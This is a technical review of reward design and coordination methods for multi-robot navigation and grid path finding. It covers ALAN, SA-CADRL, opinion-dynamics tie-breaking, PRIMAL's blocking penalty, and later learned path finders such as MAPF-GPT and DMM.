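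| γ | Score for walking away | Probability of choosing it again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 89% |

This agent keeps going the wrong way because any unobstructed move scores well at high γ, not because it is deferring to anyone. It has also unlearned that walking towards its goal scored better.

The sweep measures more than courtesy, because changing γ also affects how long an agent persists with a detour, including one that benefits no agent.

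ALAN's softmax rule gave the best results of the three selection methods that Godoy and colleagues tried. One alternative chose a random move in a fixed 10% of decisions, and the other favoured moves that the agent had seldom tried. Agents did best when they remembered scores for one to five seconds. With a shorter memory they forgot which moves had worked, and with a longer one they relied on outdated scores.

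### Searching for better sets of moves

Godoy and colleagues also searched for better sets of moves than the plain one. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes random changes and tends to keep those that help.

The search starts with two moves, one straight towards the goal and one in a random direction. In each round, it changes the angle of one move, adds a move close to an existing one, or removes any move except the one towards the goal. It then runs ALAN several times with the new set and averages T, which is the mean travel time plus three standard deviations.

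If the new set is faster, it normally replaces the old one. A slower set can also replace it, with probability exp(−d/K) apart from a correction factor, where d is how many seconds slower it is and K is a setting that falls during the search. For example, a set that is 5 seconds slower has a 61% chance of being accepted when K is 10 and a 0.7% chance when K is 1. The program also makes smaller changes and runs more simulations per set as the search goes on. It returns the fastest set it has found.

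Accepting slower sets early on helps the search escape local minima. The value of a move depends on which other moves are available, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements could get stuck with a mediocre set, much as a robot in a corridor gets stuck when it takes only steps towards its goal.

Six of the eight scenarios contain walls or other obstacles. The set of moves learned for each of these six includes one or more that take the agent at least partly backwards.

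| Scenario | Moves in the learned set | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 3 | Towards the goal, and two backward moves, one to each side |
| Congested | 3 | Towards the goal, and two backward moves, one to each side |
| Crowd | 3 | Towards the goal, sideways and backward |
| Intersection | 2 | Towards the goal and backward |
| Bidirectional | 6 | Mostly towards the agent's right |
| Blocks | 9 | Mostly towards the goal, but uneven between left and right |

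Backward moves are useful here because obstacles limit the ways round a jam. If an agent cannot go forwards or sideways, it can make room only by retreating. At the congested exit and in the Deadlock corridor, the two backward moves spread the retreating agents to the left and right of the opening, which clears the middle and avoids a new jam on one side. At the intersection, stepping back opens space in the centre.

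In the two scenarios without obstacles, Incoming and Circle, the agents learn a strong bias towards moving to one side. The lone agent in Incoming uses this bias to get round the oncoming group, and the 80 agents in Circle form a vortex as they reach the middle.

The search scored each set by travel time alone, so it kept the backward moves because they made the whole crowd faster. But which moves are in the set also affects how often agents yield. A stopped agent that remembers only scores of zero picks a move at random. With the plain set, three of its eight moves point backwards, so it tries to retreat 38% of the time, compared with 67% with the Deadlock set. A designer can therefore make agents back up more often by changing the set, without changing the reward.

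The bias to the right in the Bidirectional set solves a coordination problem that the courtesy weight in the yielding game left open. Two agents that meet head-on can pass without taking different roles if each moves to its own right. All the agents use the same set, so the bias works as a shared convention, and in the simulations the two groups formed lanes.

In all eight scenarios, ALAN did significantly better with the set learned for that scenario than with the plain set. The general set, optimised on five scenarios together, also beat the plain set in most cases, including Intersection and Crowd, which the search had not used. In Bidirectional, the third scenario the search had not used, the general set did about as well as the plain one. Half of the general set's moves point backwards, and they are uneven between left and right. The sets learned for single scenarios did significantly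 better than the general set everywhere except in Congested and Incoming.

### Larger crowds and failed moves

ALAN's advantage over ORCA grows with the size of the crowd. At the intersection, Godoy and colleagues found a noticeable difference with 40 or more agents. In the Crowd scenario, the two methods performed similarly with 350 agents, and the gap widened as the number increased. The 2015 version showed a similar pattern when agents left a room through one door or three. Their delay grew roughly in proportion to their number with ALAN, but more than proportionally with ORCA.

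At very high densities, however, ALAN has difficulty getting all the agents to their goals if their paths conflict. Godoy and colleagues put this limit at about one agent per square metre. Each agent is a disc one metre across, so at that density the agents cover 79% of the floor. Even the densest packing of equal discs covers only about 91%, so the agents have little space to back into, however polite they are. About 1,850 agents can run in real time under these conditions, so lack of space becomes a problem well before computation does.

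Godoy and colleagues also tested agents whose motors sometimes failed to carry out the chosen move. The overhead rose gradually with the probability of failure. In the Incoming scenario, the effect was barely noticeable until more than 70% of moves failed, because the lone agent needs to change direction only twice, once to avoid the group and once to return to its path. At the congested exit, where the best move changes often, the overhead was visibly higher once about 20% of moves failed.

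### Limits and later tests

All of ALAN's tests took place in simulation, and several of its assumptions make yielding easier than it would be for real robots. Each agent knows the exact positions and velocities of the others in every direction, including behind it. A robot with a forward-facing camera would have more trouble detecting whether it had room to back up. Godoy and colleagues suggest combining ALAN with existing methods for handling uncertain positions, but they did not test this.

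The agents are also discs that can move in any direction without turning, with no limit on acceleration. An agent can go from full speed ahead to full speed in reverse in one 50-millisecond step, an acceleration of 60 m/s², or about six times that of gravity. Real robots would need time to brake and, if they could not drive backwards, to turn round. During that time the other robot would still be waiting, and the yielding robot would not yet have benefited from yielding.

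An agent is also not guaranteed to choose the best move. Because ALAN does not plan ahead, a large obstacle across an agent's path may keep it from ever reaching its goal. A robot in a building would probably need a route planner as well.

Every agent in each ALAN test used ALAN, so the experiments do not show how well a polite agent copes among selfish ones. Godoy and colleagues suggested studying mixed groups and real robots in future work.

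A limited search turned up only one later test of ALAN, the 2020 comparison in which Godoy and colleagues found that C-Nav did better. That test compared two complete systems without varying ALAN's reward, so the 2015 and 2017 sweeps remain the most direct evidence on the politeness term.

The C-Nav paper isolates C-Nav's own politeness term. In all six scenarios, agents with this term reached their goals faster on average than C-Nav agents that scored only their own progress. The difference was largest in Intersection, Bidirectional and Circle. In ALAN's sweep, by contrast, removing politeness caused no clear loss in Bidirectional or Circle. A score based on how obstructed the neighbours are may therefore help in more situations than one based on how obstructed the agent itself is, though only among agents that can broadcast. The paper also includes trials in which three wheeled robots ran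 C-Nav, not ALAN.

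## Rewarding a shared passing rule: the SA-CADRL robots

The rightward bias that let ALAN agents form lanes came from a search that scored only travel time. A designer can also write the passing side into the reward, as researchers did for SA-CADRL in 2017. Their robots lose reward when they are on the wrong side of another agent.

### CADRL and its accidental convention

SA-CADRL builds on CADRL, short for collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning. In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to estimate how soon an agent will reach its goal, given its own state and the position, velocity and size of a neighbour. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, discounted so that a late arrival is worth less. It loses 0.25 for a collision and a smaller amount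 for coming within 20 centimetres of the neighbour.

The agent chooses each move from 35 velocities. For each one, it predicts the scene a second later, assuming the neighbour keeps its recent velocity. It then picks the velocity with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated value.

Training began with 500 journeys generated by ORCA and continued with self-play, in which both agents used the network. In this second stage, Chen and colleagues added a courtesy term that subtracted 0.1 from an agent's training value if the agent lost less than 1 second on its journey while its neighbour lost more than 2. They call this term crucial because agents trained without it often drove straight at their goals and left the neighbour to yield, but they give no figures for those agents.

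The term uses the neighbour's actual delay, which ALAN's politeness score could only estimate. The training program has access to both journeys, and the trained agents can act on what they learned without exchanging messages. However, the term penalises every one-sided wait as aggression. If a corridor has room for only one robot and the best solution is for the other to wait three seconds, the robot that goes first still loses 0.1.

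In random encounters among two to eight agents in open rooms, CADRL's average delay was 32% to 55% lower than ORCA's.

CADRL agents also developed a preference for passing on one side, which nobody had designed. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) reports that two identical agents meeting head-on passed on the right, even when they started slightly out of line, but two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The preference depended largely on the network's initial weights and the random encounters it trained on, so a designer could not control it.

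### A penalty for the wrong side

SA-CADRL (the first two letters stand for "socially aware") adds one term to CADRL's reward:

R_norm = q if the agent is in a penalised state, and 0 otherwise

Here q is a fixed penalty. The penalised states for a right-hand rule depend on where the other agent is, measured along and across the line from the agent to its goal:

- **Passing:** the other agent is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right, and is coming the other way (the headings differ by more than 135°).
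- **Overtaking:** a slower agent is up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to the left, and is going roughly the same way.
- **Crossing:** the other agent is within 2 metres and its heading points 45° to 135° to the right of the agent's own, with a further condition on their relative motion.

The passing and crossing penalties apply only while the agent is more than 3 metres from its goal. Swapping left and right gives the left-hand rule.

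Suppose two identical robots approach each other in a wide hall at 1 m/s, and each has to move 0.4 metres sideways to get past. Without the extra term, they arrive equally soon whether both move to their own left or both move to their own right, so both choices earn the same reward. With the term, they are penalised if both move left. Each then has the other about 0.8 metres to its right, and because they close at 2 m/s, each spends about 1.5 seconds in the penalised zone and loses q at every step there. If both move right, neither is penalised.

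Two robots that meet head-on in a hall need to make the same choice, unlike the agents in the yielding game, so the reward can resolve the encounter even if both robots run the same policy.

Chen and colleagues argue that it is hard to specify how people walk but easy to specify what they avoid. The zones need not be precise, since a slight penalty on one side is enough to break the tie in a symmetric encounter. In other encounters, the agent must weigh the penalty against travel time, and it may take a longer path to stay on the correct side.

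### Training and test results

The right-handed policy converged within 700 training episodes, meaning it chose the desired side in every validation case. Convergence took 1,250 episodes when the penalised zones were 30% smaller, and larger zones could make training unstable. Zone size had little effect on the final behaviour as long as training converged, because an agent that follows the rule stays out of the zones.

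Exploration was harder because a journey can last a few hundred steps, and random single moves rarely turn a pass on the left into a pass on the right. Chen and colleagues therefore had the program mirror some recorded journeys and train the network on both versions. Without this step, some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. The program also stored journeys that ended in collisions separately and drew on them at every update, since at least 90% of random encounters were too easy for the network to learn much from.

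CADRL had learned only from pairs, but for SA-CADRL, Chen and colleagues trained a network on groups of up to four. They made three versions: one without the side penalty, one left-handed and one right-handed. They tested all three on 200 random encounters, including the mirror image of each so that the set favoured neither side. Extra time is the average delay compared with driving straight to the goal at full speed. The last three columns give the share of behaviour that fitted the right-hand rule.

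| Agents | Policy | Extra time (s) | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ORCA | 0.46 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | CADRL | 0.25 | 63% | 62% | 57% |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, no side penalty | 0.27 | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 0.30 | 2% | 15% | 14% |
| 2 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 0.31 | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| 4 | ORCA | 0.86 | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | CADRL | 0.41 | 69% | 59% | 54% |
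| 4 | SA-CADRL, no side penalty | 0.44 | 67% | 67% | 38% |
| 4 | SA-CADRL, left-handed | 0.49 | 17% | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | SA-CADRL, right-handed | 0.46 | 88% | 71% | 70% |

Pairs trained without the side penalty already had a convention of passing on the right, which they did 90% of the time, but they also overtook on the right, which mixed the two rules. The penalty let the designers choose which convention the agents learned and made it consistent.

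The passing rule slowed the agents only slightly. Chen and colleagues report about 20% more extra time, which matches a comparison with CADRL. Compared with the same network without the side penalty, extra time rose by 11% to 15% for two agents and 5% to 11% for four, or at most 0.05 seconds per journey.

These tests show that the agents learned the rule, but not that the rule prevents standstills. The encounters took place in open space, and the measure of right-handedness uses the same zones as the penalty. The side penalty did not make the agents faster on average in any of these tests.

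Chen and colleagues also put the right-handed policy on a wheeled robot in a university building. The robot drove at a walking pace of 1.2 m/s to ten random goals, which were more than 50 metres apart on average. About ten ordinary passers-by a minute came within 2 metres of it. A safety driver followed five metres behind and never had to take over. The robot generally passed people on the right and overtook them on the left, although the paper gives no counts. The trial had no comparison run without the side penalty, and the pedestrians could step aside themselves, so it provides little evidence of how much the penalty contributed.

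### Later work on passing rules

Norm penalties have since become standard. The 2025 survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* lists them among the usual reward terms, along with penalties for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people.

Recent designs differ in how heavily they weigh the rule. In *NormGym* (2026), a test environment where agents face a hidden movement rule, an agent loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each completed goal. An episode has two goals, so one violation cancels the reward for both, and an agent that maximises its reward has no reason to take a forbidden shortcut. *NormGym* also penalises an agent only for moves it chose, not for moves another agent forced by pushing it. SA-CADRL penalises an agent even if its neighbour caused the violation by swerving onto the wrong side.

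In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) teach a robot that can already navigate to keep to a required side of pedestrians. They leave its trained policy fixed and train a second, smaller policy that selects among the moves the first can produce. The robot loses 0.25 in reward, the same as for a collision, whenever it is on the wrong side of the pedestrians. In a simulated corridor with five pedestrians, it learned to keep left or right as required and reached its goal about as reliably and quickly as before.

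Nagahisa and colleagues then trained a real robot among virtual pedestrians for 500 episodes. A rival method collected more total reward, but it took longer to reach the goal under both rules and succeeded much less often under the keep-left rule. Its total was higher partly because it included the reward for the side rule. They have not yet tested their own method with real pedestrians.

Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, leave the passing side out of the reward. They train a planner that chooses a target winding number for each neighbour. This number measures how far the line between two agents turns as they pass, and its sign gives the passing side. A complete head-on pass is half a turn, so its winding number is 0.5 in one direction and −0.5 in the other. A separate controller then steers to match the target while avoiding collisions. The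 reward covers only collisions, close approaches and reaching the goal, so the agents have to develop any convention themselves. In simulation the system did better than ORCA and CADRL, especially in dense and symmetric encounters. However, they trained a separate planner for each number of agents.

Conventions do not always emerge from the task alone. In the pedestrian–vehicle game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), agents that received only the task reward coordinated poorly. Agents also rewarded for predictability, aligned values and awareness of advantage performed as well as language models prompted with the same principles.

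### Where a side rule does not help

A side rule works only where two agents fit side by side. In a corridor exactly one robot wide, the oncoming robot can only be straight ahead. This puts it outside SA-CADRL's passing zone under either rule, so the side penalty is always zero. In a slightly wider corridor, keeping right presses each robot against a wall, but one of them still has to back out, and the rule does not determine which one.

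The rule also works only if all the robots share it. If a robot that keeps right meets one that keeps left, both move towards the same wall and are still face to face. If one robot in ten keeps left and robots meet at random, 18% of meetings are between robots of different kinds. A robot with a learned policy can still react to what it sees, and Chen and colleagues showed in 2016 that a CADRL agent veered further to avoid an agent that would not move aside. But their later work did not pair robots that keep left with robots that keep right.

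*Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) objects that the behaviour of policies such as SA-CADRL is hard to predict or guarantee, and that these policies typically handle local encounters without keeping a whole group of robots consistent.

### Opinion dynamics as a tie-breaker

Robots can also leave the choice open until they meet and then amplify whatever small difference exists between them. Opinion dynamics is a family of equations that does this. Each robot keeps a number z, its opinion, where a positive value means one role (say, going first) and a negative value the other. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, use this equation for the first of two robots that need opposite roles:

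dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

The second robot uses the same equation with z₁ and z₂ swapped. The first term pulls the opinion back to zero. The second term pushes it away from the other robot's opinion, with a strength set by the attention ρ and the gain κ. The tanh function is nearly a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, which keeps the opinions from growing without limit.

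For small opinions, tanh(x) is close to x. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference D = z₁ − z₂ changes at the rate (2ρκ − d)D. If ρ is below d/(2κ), the difference shrinks to zero and both robots stay undecided. If ρ is above that value, the difference grows exponentially until one robot's opinion is firmly positive and the other's is firmly negative. With d, ρ and κ all equal to 3, as in one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the growth rate is 15. A difference of 0.001 grows a hundredfold in about 0.3 units of time, and the opinions settle near 1 and −1. A difference of exactly zero would stay zero, but real sensors are never that precise.

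*Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) applied the idea to a robot's choice of whether to pass a person on the left or right. The robot's attention rises as the person approaches. Past a critical level, going straight becomes unstable, so the robot commits to one side even if the person keeps walking straight at it. *AVOCADO* (2024) notes that such early methods changed only the robot's heading and did not guarantee collision avoidance.

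Alghamdi and Park (2025), in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors*, took on the case that a side rule cannot solve, a corridor with room for one robot. In their simulations, two to four robots have to agree on the order in which they go through. Two robots have two possible orders, three have six and four have 24. Each robot holds an opinion on every order and repeats this cycle every second:

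1. It compares the path each neighbour has just taken with the path that neighbour would have taken under each order.
2. It raises its opinion of the orders that fit what it saw.
3. It picks an order at random, favouring those with higher opinions, and follows its own part of the plan.

Alghamdi and Park ran at least 40 trials of each scenario. Close to 100% succeeded, even when each robot tracked only some of the others. None succeeded when each robot treated all the others as fixed obstacles. This comparison shows some coordination is necessary, but it is a weak test of this particular method.

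A decision model breaks the tie here, and the robots learn no policy and receive no reward for letting others through. The designers can still influence who waits. In one three-robot scenario, the robots settled on an order that put robot 1 last in 42% of runs. When Alghamdi and Park gave the robots an initial bias towards orders with robot 1 in the middle, robot 1 never went last. In another scenario, starting opinions based on distance made the robot nearest the corridor go first in all 30 runs.

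The method assumes that every robot knows the others' destinations and has the same precomputed paths. Alghamdi and Park used no more than four robots because larger groups made the space too congested for the robots to get past one another, even after agreeing on an order.

Qi and colleagues tested what happens when two vehicles follow different strategies. In their simulation, the vehicles have to swap places in a narrow passage, so one must pull into a side bay. Either vehicle can do this, which gives two good outcomes, A and B. Some vehicles always play their part in A, and others in B. A third kind follows a priority rule that lets the vehicle nearer the bottleneck go first. Opinion-guided vehicles keep both outcomes open and choose according to how the other vehicle moves. The table gives the success rate over 100 runs of each pairing.

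| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: always A | Vehicle 2: always B | Vehicle 2: priority rule | Vehicle 2: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Priority rule | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Opinion-guided | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A fixed plan always works if both vehicles have the same plan and always fails if their plans are opposite, because then both give way or both go ahead. The priority rule fails in 24% of runs even when both vehicles use it, because noise and delay can give them different results for which vehicle is nearer. An opinion-guided vehicle can recover from such an error because its opinion still moves towards one of the two good outcomes.

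The reward for these vehicles has no courtesy term either. Each is rewarded for reaching its own goal and penalized for delay and collisions. One yields because that is its best response once the other has committed to going.

The method also worked for two robot arms that had to cross the same space above a table. They finished their task in all 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 when one arm always had priority and 3 of 20 when the arms ignored each other's opinions.

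Qi and colleagues' guarantee covers two agents that choose between two options. With more than two, the equations no longer ensure that the agents take compatible roles. Alghamdi and Park could use up to four robots because their robots all had to agree on one order instead of taking opposite roles, but the number of orders to consider grows rapidly as robots are added. Both methods also require some shared knowledge in advance. Qi and colleagues' vehicles know each other's goals and which outcomes count as acceptable, and the guarantee holds only if the other vehicle acts to bring about one of those outcomes.

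## Penalising agents that block others: PRIMAL on grid maps

A passing rule helps when two agents are both moving, but not when one has already reached its goal and is blocking the only route. Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this in *PRIMAL* by penalising agents that block others.

PRIMAL addresses multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the problem of moving many agents to their goals, usually on a grid, without collisions. At each time step, an agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays still. It sees only the 10 × 10 cells around it, including obstacles, other agents and the directions of those agents' goals. It also knows the direction and distance to its own goal. All agents run copies of the same neural network.

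When Sartoretti and colleagues trained agents with an earlier, purely selfish method, the agents learned to reach their goals quickly and never leave, even when this kept other agents from reaching theirs. Leaving would have ended the episode sooner and earned every agent more, because each agent receives a large reward once all of them are on their goals at the same time.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
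| Moving one cell | −0.3 |
| Staying still away from the goal | −0.5 |
| Staying still on the goal | 0 |
| Colliding with another agent | −2 |
| All agents on their goals at once | +20 |
| Staying on the goal while blocking another agent | −2 |

The last row is the blocking penalty, which Sartoretti and colleagues added to an otherwise ordinary set of rewards.

### Testing whether an agent is in the way

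The training program uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to decide which agents are blocking others. It computes an agent's shortest path to its goal with all the other agents in place, then removes one of them and computes the path again. If the new path is more than 10 steps shorter, the removed agent counts as blocking.

In the map below, # marks a wall. Agent B has stopped on its goal in the lower gap, and agent C's goal is G.

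```
. . . . . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. C . B . G .
```

With B in place, C has to go up six rows, across four columns and down six rows, which takes 16 steps. Without B, the path takes 4 steps. The difference is 12, so B is blocking C and loses 2 points for each step it stays.

If the wall were one row shorter, the difference would be exactly 10. The paper is inconsistent about this case, giving the threshold as "10 or more steps" in one place and as more than 10 in another. Sartoretti and colleagues chose the threshold to match the agents' field of view. An agent cannot see whether a longer way round exists, so they thought it better for the blocking agent to move.

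The rewards in the table show why B would otherwise stay. To let C through, B can move right, move up, wait two steps while C passes, and then return. B loses 2.2 points over these four moves and two waits, whereas it would lose none by staying. If B and C are the only agents, both then collect 20 points, so stepping aside is clearly better. But B has to make six suitable choices in a row before it discovers this, and it loses points on each one.

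With more agents, the finishing reward may come too late to affect B's choice. PRIMAL's discount factor is 0.95, so 20 points that arrive after 50 steps are worth only about 1.5 when B decides. B would lose about 1.9 points by manoeuvring, after the same discounting. If slower agents elsewhere delay the finish until then, B gets more by staying put. The blocking penalty removes this problem because B immediately loses nearly as many points for one step of blocking as for the whole manoeuvre.

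Yielding repeatedly earns nothing, so an agent also cannot exploit the penalty as a robot could exploit a point for every neighbour it lets past. The definition leaves gaps, however. If two agents park one behind the other in a narrow corridor, removing either one leaves the path closed, so neither counts as blocking. An agent that stands just off its goal and obstructs the same passage receives the usual penalty of 0.5 per step instead of 2. Forcing another agent into an 8-step detour carries no penalty, although a reward based on the best outcome left to neighbours would reflect the delay.

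The check requires the whole map and every agent's position and goal, which an agent with a 10 × 10 view does not have at run time. Sartoretti and colleagues therefore gave the network a separate output that learns to predict whether the agent is blocking anyone, with the simulator's result as the training label. They describe this as giving the agent an "explanation" of the penalty. Learning to make this prediction helps shape the parts of the network that the policy also uses, but the trained agent does not use the prediction itself to choose moves.

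### How much the penalty helped

Sartoretti and colleagues first tried a more general remedy, giving joint rewards to agents within the same field of view so that each would gain from its neighbours' success. They dropped it because it made no noticeable difference to behaviour. They describe the trial as brief and give no figures, so it is weak evidence against joint rewards. Still, the blocking penalty has an advantage for learning, since it goes only to the agent that can fix the problem.

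The final method combines the penalty with two other measures. In half of the training episodes, a central planner called ODrM* controls all the agents, and the network learns to imitate its moves. Training also favours small maps with many obstacles, because agents on large, open maps seldom meet, so they have little chance to learn to coordinate.

Removing any one of the penalty, the demonstrations or the harder maps led to a worse policy, with longer episodes during training. Sartoretti and colleagues published this comparison only as training curves, which do not show how often agents still blocked each other. They also did not test separately whether the blocking prediction helped.

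PRIMAL's test results are now mainly of historical interest. In an empty world of 160 × 160 cells, it had a near-perfect success rate with up to 1,024 agents, while the central planners ran out of time. In a medium-sized world with few obstacles, it solved more than 60% of cases with 512 agents. In a small world dense with obstacles, its performance began to decline with more than 8 agents, whereas ODrM* could handle up to 64.

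A run counts as a success only if every agent reaches its goal, which is a demanding standard for large teams. If agents failed independently, a 60% success rate with 512 agents would mean that each agent failed in about one run in a thousand. Even in PRIMAL's failed runs, most agents usually reached their goals quickly.

The pattern still limits what these results show about the penalty. In an empty world, going around a stationary agent adds only about two steps, so the penalty rarely applies. The penalty should matter most in small, dense worlds, where PRIMAL performed worst.

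Pham and Bera (2023), in *Optimizing Crowd-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding through Local Communication with Graph Neural Networks*, kept PRIMAL's rewards and ten-step test but added a congestion term. An agent loses 0.5 when it enters a crowded area and gains 0.5 when it leaves one. An area counts as crowded if the ratio of agents to free cells in the surrounding 5 × 5 cells reaches a threshold between 0.7 and 1.

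The congestion term is close to the potential-based form that Ng, Harada and Russell identified, because the rewards for entering and leaving a crowd nearly cancel out. It can steer agents away from likely jams while they learn, but unlike the blocking penalty, it barely changes which behaviour scores best overall. Pham and Bera report success rates up to 35% better than earlier methods. Their agents also exchange messages and follow a different training schedule, so this result does not show how much the congestion term contributed.

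### Learning to yield from examples

The strongest recent policies without messages are trained with no reward at all, so they have no blocking penalty. In *MAPF-GPT*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) trained a network purely to imitate LaCAM, a fast central planner. They ran the planner on 3.75 million problems and extracted a billion pairs of an agent's observation and its next action. Because LaCAM plans for all the agents together, its solutions include cases where one agent makes way for another.

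Agents in these problems stay on the map after reaching their goals, so they can still block others. Waiting made up almost 40% of the moves in the original data, largely because agents that had reached their goals stood still while the rest finished. Andreychuk and colleagues discarded 80% of the moves in which an agent waited on its goal, to keep these moves from dominating the training.

MAPF-GPT did better on random maps and in mazes than SCRIMP and DCC, two learned methods whose agents, unlike MAPF-GPT's, exchange messages. On city maps, the largest version of MAPF-GPT matched SCRIMP and beat DCC, but SCRIMP was best in a warehouse with more than 128 agents.

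MAPF-GPT agents need some information they could not easily sense. Each receives its neighbours' positions, goals and recent moves, and the next step that would take each neighbour closer to its goal. When Andreychuk and colleagues withheld the goals, success in mazes fell only from 74.6% to 71.6%, but it fell to 37.6% when they withheld the next steps. An agent can work out its own next step from its map of distances, so most of the loss probably came from not knowing where its neighbours were heading. PRIMAL agents also see their neighbours' goals. In a warehouse, a central system could supply this information, but robots that don't share such a system would have to infer it.

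Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, improved the policy by looking for the moments when its agents got into trouble. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Let the policy run on a new problem.
2. At every 16th step, use a fast planner to estimate the total cost of finishing from there.
3. Find the interval in which this cost rose the most.
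4. Have a slower, better planner solve the problem from the start of that interval, and train the policy on the first 32 steps of the solution.

A version with 2 million parameters trained this way matched or beat the original with 85 million. A common alternative, which records only the planner's next move in each situation, performed worse than ordinary further training. Andreychuk and colleagues suggest that stuck agents need a whole sequence of correct moves to get free. B faces the same difficulty in the small map, where the first step aside achieves nothing unless the other steps follow.

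The improved policy also brought every agent to its goal in a test with 524,288 agents on a huge empty map, and 99.9% of agents in a test with 1,048,576. Every goal was within 64 cells of its agent's starting point. As with PRIMAL, an empty map tests scale much more than yielding.

### What messages add

In 2026 the best policies with messages overtook those without. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) introduced LC-MAPF, a policy trained on the same kind of planner data. Before each move, its agents exchange four rounds of messages with up to 12 neighbours. The network learns what the messages should contain from whether the agents' final moves match the planner's.

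LC-MAPF's success rate equalled or exceeded that of both message-free policies on all four types of map. Vyaltsev and colleagues also limited how many messages each agent could receive in mazes, counting its own as one:

| Agents | 1 (own only) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 28% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 6% | 18% | 58% | 79% | 87% |

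The left-hand column makes messages look more valuable than they are, because this policy learned to rely on them. Over the six team sizes tested, LC-MAPF solved about 97% of the mazes with all its messages and about 40% when agents received only their own. The 6-million-parameter version of MAPF-GPT, which never had messages, solved about 75% in the same benchmark. LC-MAPF with all its messages still has a clear advantage, although the larger and improved versions of MAPF-GPT narrow it.

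Messages alone do not determine which agent goes first. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, tested this with two agents that have to swap ends in a corridor one cell wide, where one of them can step aside into a single side cell. They trained four policies on two expert solutions, one in which the first agent yields and one in which the second does. Then they sampled the agents' moves at the point where either solution was still possible.

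| Policy | One goes, one waits | Both wait | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-MAPF | 49.9% | 22.7% | 27.4% |
| MAGAT+ | 49.5% | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| HMAGAT | 50.3% | 22.5% | 27.1% |
| DMM | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The first three policies all exchange messages, yet they do about as well as if each agent tossed a coin. Each agent has learned that the expert goes half the time and waits half the time. But after the messages end, each agent picks its move at random, independently of the other, so all four combinations of moves come up about equally often. The agents in the yielding game had the same problem.

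In DMM, short for Decentralized Master-Mind, agents coordinate their random choices by sharing them before they act. Each agent starts with a random preference among its five possible moves. In every round it sends this preference to its neighbours, reads theirs, draws a provisional move and shifts its preference towards that move. After four rounds it makes the move it prefers most. If one agent leans towards going, the other can lean towards waiting. When Vyaltsev and colleagues allowed 12 rounds, the share of valid outcomes rose to 99.9%.

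The exchange works only with suitable training, in which the program often replaces an agent's provisional move with the expert's so that neighbours learn to respond to sensible intentions. When Vyaltsev and colleagues phased these replacements out completely, DMM fell back to about 50%.

Two agents on their own can try again. If the simulator turns colliding moves into waits and the odds stay the same each time, they get through after two attempts on average. On crowded maps, such delays can affect many other agents. With 256 agents on city maps, the best version of DMM solved 92.2% of problems, compared with 80.5% for LC-MAPF.

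That version of DMM also had further training with a shared reward, an idea PRIMAL's designers had abandoned. The reward combines how long agents spend away from their goals with how many of their attempted moves are blocked. It averages both over the team and is the same for every agent, so an agent standing in a doorway loses reward when it delays another. This training generally improved success.

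Two differences from PRIMAL may explain why a shared reward was useful here. DMM had already learned to imitate an expert, and the training compared 24 attempts at the same problem, which makes it easier to tell whether the agents' choices helped the team. However, Vyaltsev and colleagues did not compare the shared reward with individual ones.

### Central help with collisions

The largest recent results also depend on a central program that has access to all the agents' positions and resolves conflicts between their chosen moves. With such a program, DMM solved 1,598 of 1,600 problems in a standard benchmark, more than any search-based planner in the comparison, and brought more than a million agents to their goals in each of four large mazes. These agents move one whole cell at a time, so the results may not carry over to corridors in continuous space, where robots have to brake and turn.

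Such corrections can change which policy ranks highest. When Vyaltsev and colleagues added them to the policies in the LC-MAPF study, MAPF-GPT, which uses no messages, had the highest success rate on random maps. They therefore left the corrections out of their main comparison.

*PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to PRIMAL that uses both messages and central corrections. It also gives agents information about blocking at run time, whereas PRIMAL used it only in training. If removing an agent's goal cell would split the map in two, the agent receives a count of the other agents that could not reach their goals with that cell occupied. In the small map above, B's count would be zero because the upper gap is open, but one if that gap were closed. The calculation ignores where other agents are standing, so it also identifies two agents parked one behind the other.

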